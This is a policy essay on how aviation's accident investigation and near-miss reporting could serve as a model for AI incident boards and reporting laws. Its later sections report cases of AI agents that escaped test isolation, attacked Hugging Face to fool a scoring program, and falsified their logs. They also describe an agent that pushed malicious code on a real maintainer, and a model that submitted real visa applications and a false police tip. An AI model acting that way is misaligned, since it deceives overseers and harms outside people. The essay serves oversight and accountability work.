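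Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will not have to prove negligence, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, including some open-weight models.

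### Losses too large to insure

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Specialists such as Armilla, which sells through Lloyd's of London, do cover AI failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with its own safety standard and audits, much as car insurers paid for crash tests.

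Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If the businesses all use the same AI model, and claims arise only from a flaw that affects all of them, there is a 1 percent chance of 10,000 claims and a 99 percent chance of none. The average is still 100, but 10,000 claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

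The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $100 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The precaution would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm, ten times its cost. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $50 million a year, and it would not pay for the precaution because of liability alone. It may still do so to protect its reputation or because its leaders think it is right. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover.

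Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. This secures quick payment for victims but does not limit the damage. The cap is now about $16 billion, while Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

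The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. A court would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had come, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. The method also works only if a smaller harm happens first and someone outside the company finds out about it.

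## Independent investigation of accidents

Air accident investigators try to find out why a crash happened so that others can prevent the next one. Under ICAO's standards, an investigation's only purpose is prevention, and it must not apportion blame or liability. Courts decide who should pay when someone sues over a crash.

### From the first call to probable cause

In the United States, an airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. The board keeps a team on call that normally leaves for the site within hours. Under ICAO's rules, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives.

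The investigators first secure the wreckage and the two recorders. On a newer American airliner, the flight data recorder stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's conversation, alarms and other sounds. Each recorder has a case built to survive impact, fire and deep water, and a beacon that sends out pulses of sound if the aircraft sinks.

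The NTSB has only about 400 employees to cover aviation, railways, roads, shipping and pipelines, so it relies on outside experts through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. The FAA always takes part. Each party sends technical staff, but may not send lawyers or insurers. The staff join groups on subjects such as engines, weather or human performance, each led by an NTSB investigator.

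Under this arrangement, companies facing lawsuits help to gather the evidence. In 2000, RAND researchers warned that this conflict of interest threatened the NTSB's work, and urged it to use more outside experts. The parties do check one another, since a union has an incentive to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots, but this check is weaker when only one party understands the system that failed.

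Each group produces a factual report, which the board publishes. The parties may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff do the analysis. The board's five members then vote on the probable cause and on recommendations, usually one to two years after the accident. They can issue urgent recommendations at any time.

### What investigators may not do

The NTSB was attached to the Department of Transportation when it opened in 1967. Congress separated the two in 1974 because the board often had to criticise the department's agencies.

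American law also bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can use the staff's factual reports, but they can't show a jury the board's view of the cause. This gives companies and crews less reason to fight the investigators over their conclusions. The protection is partial, because the FAA can still punish a pilot and prosecutors can open their own case.

The NTSB can subpoena evidence but cannot order changes. The FAA must answer each recommendation within 90 days, and the board publishes its assessment of the answer. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. If the board could give orders, it would have to weigh costs as a regulator does, and it would later investigate crashes in which its own orders had played a part. The Department of Commerce was in that position when it investigated the 1935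 crash that killed Senator Cutting.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, took charge because the aircraft was French and had come down in international waters.

In its last minutes the aircraft had automatically transmitted 24 maintenance messages. They showed that its speed readings had become inconsistent, probably because ice had blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. Without waiting for more evidence, European and American regulators had by September 2009 ordered airlines to replace that type of probe on the A330 and the similar A340.

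The BEA needed the flight recorders to learn why three trained pilots had lost an aircraft that could still fly, which the blocked probes did not explain. The recorders' beacons were built to last 30 days, but searchers did not hear them. Two further searches with sonar also failed.

The BEA then asked Metron, an American consultancy, to recalculate the wreck's likely location. Earlier searchers had mostly discounted the area near the last known position because they had heard no beacon there. Suppose that area starts with a 50 percent chance of holding the wreck. If each of the two beacons independently has a 20 percent chance of failing, both fail 4 percent of the time, and hearing neither cuts the area's chance to about 4 percent. If the crash was likely to damage both at once, so that both fail 25 percent of the time, the area's chance falls only to 20 percent. Metron allowed for a double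 failure and directed the search back to that area. In April 2011 an underwater vehicle found the wreckage there within about a week, 3,900 metres down.

Both recorders were readable after nearly two years. When the speed readings failed, the autopilot switched off and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computer treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back.

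The BEA's final report, in July 2012, found that the copilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. In 2014, ICAO issued standards for training pilots to prevent and recover from such upsets, and European and American regulators made the training compulsory for airline pilots. The American rule responded to the Colgan Air crash of 2009 as well as to Air France 447. ICAO also tripled the required life of the beacons to 90 days. A separate criminal case against Air France and Airbus was still in court in late 2025.

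### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the causes the NTSB identified a year later included a helicopter route too close to the runway's approach, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about instrument errors. The board also found that the FAA had failed to act on earlier recommendations about collisions.

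The NTSB made 50 new recommendations. The most disputed one is about ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position. The FAA already requires many aircraft to have the transmitter, ADS-B Out. The NTSB wants the same aircraft to carry the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. It has recommended similar steps several times over two decades. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the receiver could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

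In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In receivers. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, objected to the burden on private pilots. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, and that fitting one of American's airliners costs about $50,000. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the House's fast-track rules and fell one vote short. Graves and other committee leaders had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, to address all 50 recommendations. In a letter of 26 February, the NTSB (2026) declined to support it as introduced, because it did not require the receiver in every aircraft that must carry the transmitter. In April the House passed a broad aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10, but by mid-September Homendy and the victims' families were still asking Congress to act.

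That month the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations as "unacceptable". The rating can mean that the agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In. Its head, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA had done more about the immediate danger, ordering controllers to keep helicopters and airliners apart and finishing a review of helicopter routes in four cities.

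The FAA, unlike the NTSB, has to consider the cost to thousands of aircraft owners, so disagreement between them is not in itself a failure. But the FAA had also ignored warnings about this airport. A board that cannot give orders depends on others being embarrassed into acting, and 20 years of repeated recommendations had not achieved that.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

No American agency has the NTSB's duties for AI, so after the serious incidents of 2026 the organisations responsible decided who would investigate.

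In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board, and on 27 June another found related activity, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent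 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account. OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company, spread over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the data. It could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers said that no redaction removed information important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

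The investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Press reports had said they were trying to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours of making contact. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the program to check how they had obtained each answer, a check that OpenAI had apparently never switched on.

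Much else stayed unanswered, partly because the investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and a period that ended on 13 July. They could not examine the incidents during training in the months before, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Their task also excluded judging the company's safeguards and asking how training had produced the behaviour. They could not test the unreleased model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt that its staff had given the agents.

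Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back twice and giving them much fuller data when they asked. But Wijk and colleagues, who stand by their conclusions, acknowledged that while editing they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. NTSB investigators don't have that worry, because an airline can't refuse the next investigation.

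### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. It had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test and stopped everything within an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Agents took such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a rough guide at best, because some agents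 reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left.

AISI investigated itself, with full access to its transcripts. It then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It was frank about its mistakes, including giving agents open internet access without monitoring them live, but it was judging tests it had designed. It planned an independent review by METR, though the two had not agreed the scope when AISI published its account in August.

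The main open question was whether the agent understood that its targets were real, and AISI's first analysis found mixed evidence. In some replays it reported in October, AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it treated the target as part of the simulation, although it may not have treated AISI's statement as true.

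### What could serve as a flight recorder

Transcripts are the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder. They list an agent's actions and usually include its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They hold far more detail about decisions than a cockpit recording does.

Aviation rules specify what a recorder must store, and a crew cannot rewrite the flight data. OpenAI's agents, however, tampered with their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small and easy to spot, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. They found no case of an agent deleting records afterwards, but could not rule it out. Agents had gained control of the system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages.

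Developers could prevent much of this by sending records to a separate system that agents cannot reach. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and found that companies already run the basic technology for 15 of them. The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. An accident board could not assume that, so a law would have to specify what developers must record and keep, including a copy of the model, and for how long.

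A complete transcript can still mislead investigators. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions that included hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Investigators therefore need to compare what a model writes with what it does.

Investigators also need a way to read all the material. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the incident. Sol made errors and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. A permanent board would need its own computing budget and a choice of models from several developers.

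### Finding a cause in a trained network

Investigators can often identify the circumstances that made an AI model misbehave. AISI listed a hard task, instructions that wrongly implied the task had no legitimate solution, open internet access and weak monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to similar conditions, including difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop. These findings are useful because testers can change all of these conditions.

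They do not fully explain the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, agents acted against outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. To explain these actions, investigators would need to know what in the model's training caused them, and nobody can yet read that from the model's parameters.

AI investigators have one method that the BEA lacked. They can copy the model, put it back in the same situation, change one thing and see what happens. Suppose a model attacks in 10 of 100 replays with a faulty prompt and in 4 of 100 with a corrected one. The difference is 6 percentage points, but its standard error is 3.6 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 replays of each and the same rates, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Replays require access to the model, and OpenAI's investigators did not have access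 to the model that mattered most. METR has since proposed letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Air investigators don't fully explain human decisions either. The BEA could not say for certain why the pilot of Air France 447 kept pulling the nose up. It listed likely reasons, such as surprise and the confusing alarms, and recommended better training. AI investigators could also base recommendations on likely causes, but this would be riskier. Pilots are alike enough that training that helps one helps most others, whereas a model trained not to attack outsiders may learn to avoid it only in situations that resemble the training, and the developer's next model may behave differently. Investigators would have to check the remedy with new tests.

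### Proposals for an AI board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for cyberattacks. President Joe Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for a review board modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reports. That board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, opened in February 2022 and brought together officials and industry experts.

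The board published three reports. The most important, in April 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had publicly given a wrong account of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board, which had no subpoena power.

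But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, which Biden's order had made its first task. Its members served part-time, and several worked for technology companies that competed with those under review. Witnesses debated its independence and powers at a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have kept private experts on the board in a personal capacity, including some from software suppliers. Congress did not pass the bill, so the board had no statute of its own to protect it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board to be restored,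 according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 follows the NTSB much more closely. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers and forensic experts. It would not assign fault or liability, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

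| Investigator | Who chooses its members | What it can investigate | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | President, with Senate approval | Civil air accidents and major accidents in other transport | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Department of Homeland Security | Major cyberattacks | No |
| Markey's proposed board | President, with Senate approval | AI agents' attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses | Yes |
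| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | Seven questions about one incident | No |

Markey's bill would leave out most other harm from AI, such as dangerous medical advice. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face would count as critical infrastructure. The bill's other weak point is notification, because a board cannot send a team to an incident that nobody has reported. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI found out in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company told his government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox.

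A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary and other agency heads would choose some of its members. This would suit an advisory body, but it would be a poor basis for investigating the government's own oversight. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Bipartisan support could give such a board a better chance of lasting than the Cyber Safety Review Board had. To do better work than that board, it would also need full-time investigators and the power to demand evidence.

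A board would also need to know when it was in charge of an investigation. AISI's incident involved a British agency, an American model and a software project on an American platform. ICAO's rules determine which country leads the investigation when an aircraft crashes abroad, but no treaty does this for AI.

Even a board created by law might not be fully independent. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling made such dismissals easier. Only Congress could abolish a statutory board, but a president who disliked an investigation could still replace the people running it.

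## Reporting of near misses and shared safety data

American airlines came to have so few accidents that investigators had little to study. Between the Colgan Air crash in February 2009 and the Washington collision in January 2025, accidents on US passenger airlines killed two passengers. Pilots, mechanics and controllers still made mistakes every day during that period. Nearly all of these mistakes did no harm, because someone noticed in time or another safeguard worked, but they showed where the next accident might come from.

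Safety officials can also detect a change in risk much sooner from near misses than from accidents. Suppose a hazard causes an average of one crash and 1,000 near misses a year, and then becomes twice as common. Two crashes the next year would be weak evidence of this, because even the old rate would produce two or more in 26 percent of years. Near misses would rise to about 2,000. Chance alone rarely moves a yearly total of 1,000 by more than about 60, so officials could spot the change within a month.

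Reporting near misses prevents crashes only if the two have the same causes and someone acts on the reports. After the Washington collision, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of them, the two were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have found the same pattern in its own data before the collision.

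### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a controller's clearance for the approach as permission to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines.

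The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency to those who used it. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can use it.

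At least two NASA analysts read each report, looking first for urgent hazards, and they may telephone the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, return it, and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before a report enters the public database. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but cannot order a fix. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

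People who send reports get two legal protections. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they sent NASA a report within ten days. This second protection covers only inadvertent violations that do not show incompetence, and only people with no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

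### Data from every flight

Pilots cannot report what they don't notice, so many airlines copy the flight data after each trip and use software to check whether the aircraft went outside set limits, such as by descending too fast close to the runway. If 30 of every 1,000 landings at one airport exceed a limit, compared with five elsewhere, the approach procedure there is a more likely cause than the pilots.

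Pilots' unions feared that airlines and the FAA would use flight data to discipline crews. At most American airlines, only a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew. In 2001 the FAA agreed not to use data from approved programmes to punish anyone, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Since 2007 airlines have pooled flight data and crew reports through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They can compare themselves with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's records.

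In February 1997 a commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal in the United States. The team studied past accidents, listed what might have prevented each one, and ranked the measures by how much risk they would remove and how practical they were. The first measures it chose included systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead, which the FAA also required.

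The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. Some of the fall was probably luck, because the commission set its target just after 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people, and an average year was likely to be better. At first the team mainly studied accidents, so its early success is better evidence for cooperation than for near-miss reporting.

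### Whether reporting prevents accidents

No one has measured how many accidents NASA's system prevented, because it opened to the whole country at once and there was no comparison group. The best evidence on learning from near misses comes from Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Collecting reports of the less obvious kind may therefore achieve little unless someone outside the airline explains why they matter.

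There is better evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for its aviation staff, but also confidential and largely free of punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. The danger had obviously not increased 65-fold. Counts of voluntary reports make poor statistics because they can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more honest. Pilots also have the most reason to report mistakes that the FAA is likely to detect anyway, since those are the ones for which they may need protection.

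NASA warns users that its database can't show how common a problem is, and it once tried to collect data that could. From 2001 its interviewers telephoned a random sample of more than 20,000 pilots and asked how often they had experienced particular events. In 2007 NASA refused to give a journalist the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines, and released an edited version only after Congress objected.

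### What AI developers must report

AI incident laws are much newer, and they differ on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The paper's own definition includes near misses, but most binding rules exclude them.

California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains. Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

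The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") also said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The statement did not specify what would happen to a company that refused, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines near misses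 separately.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Any unsafe event or condition (voluntary) | Ten days, to qualify for leniency | NASA | Yes |
| California, S.B. 53 | Specified injuries or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public authority | Only the deception category |
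| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Only the deception category |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, other serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Two to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident |
| White House demand | "Incidents" involving a company's models | Immediately | Affected organisations and federal officials; process unsettled in October | Not stated |
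| Federal key practices | An agent's uninstructed breach of its operator's controls (voluntary) | No binding deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes |

The federal guidance covers an agent's breach of its operator's controls, whether or not the breach affects anyone outside. It excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page. It defines a near miss as an event that fell short of such a breach but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions would suit a reporting system well, but the guidance is not binding.

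### A breach below the threshold

The first serious test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how such an event can fall outside the law's reporting requirement. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold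 and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had used deception, since they might only have been using every available means to solve their task. The higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest to prove.

Snow gave the state's view more than two weeks before outside investigators reported that some agents had put false entries in their records. Those findings strengthen the case that there was deception, but it would still be unclear whether the requirement of catastrophic risk was met. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law has the order backwards, because a developer must settle these questions before it has to file the report that is meant to help settle them.

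The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that S.B. 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law, and a duty to report every small failure could overwhelm a state office. But a report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, so the threshold does not need to be so high. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the threshold is so high and reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a year was safe or incidents went unreported. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

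### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a separate case in which Anthropic told one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

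Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports such cases alongside others in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, worked around a restriction on data, and evaded limits on a web-browsing tool. The company said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

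The visa applications would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident in California, because they hurt nobody and there is no sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic. They are still a useful warning, because a model that replaces a broken practice form with a real one could do the same with a bank transfer or a prescription. Other developers run similar tests and could check theirs for links to live websites.

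The case also shows that a reporting deadline counted from discovery can start long after an incident. Anthropic found these incidents in late September, more than four months after the first application. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October, about two months after the event. They criticised the delay. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that searches its records less often has more time to report.

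Searching those records is the nearest AI equivalent to flight-data monitoring. After finding that its first search for break-ins had missed one, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the four known break-ins and nothing else as severe. A search on that scale could also yield rates, such as unauthorised submissions per million tasks. But each company sets its own search criteria, and no neutral body pools the results the way MITRE does for airlines.

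### GovAI's proposals and the reasons for silence

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

- make developers report near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses
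- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. The fourth deals with the problem of identifying whose system was involved. OpenAI did not at first know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, whereas a pilot who descends too early usually knows who was flying. The last would fill a gap in Europe. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, GovAI notes, but the EU does not require developers to share what they learn with one another.

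Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents even when they have a duty to report them, and the most obvious is liability. As Hoefer points out, a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. A developer with a duty to report but no legal protection would have its lawyers write the report, and would have less reason to look for incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a policy institute, also recommended safe harbours for this reason.

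NASA's system shows how to limit such protection. A safe harbour for AI could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts with other evidence. It could also exclude deliberate violations and late reports. Near misses are the easiest place to begin because nobody has been hurt, so immunity would deprive no one of compensation. Full immunity would be hard to justify where an AI system has injured someone. NASA's system is no precedent for it, since it excludes accidents and protects people from FAA penalties, not lawsuits.

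How candid developers are also depends on who receives their reports. A co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The force publicly called the visa applications and related incidents "fraudulent" on the day Anthropic told it about them, though some criticism of the delay was reasonable. Pilots refused to trust a similar reporting arrangement in 1975. NIST would be a better recipient because it cannot punish developers. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have NIST collect voluntary, confidential reports of events that merely raise the risk of harm. However, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information as future work.

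Competition between companies is harder to deal with. Airlines lose customers when any airline crashes, and they share safety data. AI companies would also suffer if a rival caused a disaster, but an incident report can show competitors how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. Four of the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Removing names would help less than it does in aviation, because a report about an advanced unreleased model could come from only a handful of companies. A neutral body could still publish the lesson without the training details, for example by warning all developers that agents had reached the internet through a particular kind of software.

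Publishing details of a flaw before someone fixes it also helps attackers. Security researchers already tell the affected organisation first and the public later, and a reporting body could do the same. Security therefore justifies delaying and editing public reports, but it is a poor reason to keep an incident from the government altogether. Arnold and Llerena suggest reporting the most severe events quickly and the rest periodically. This would keep a broad duty to report near misses from overwhelming the people who read the reports.

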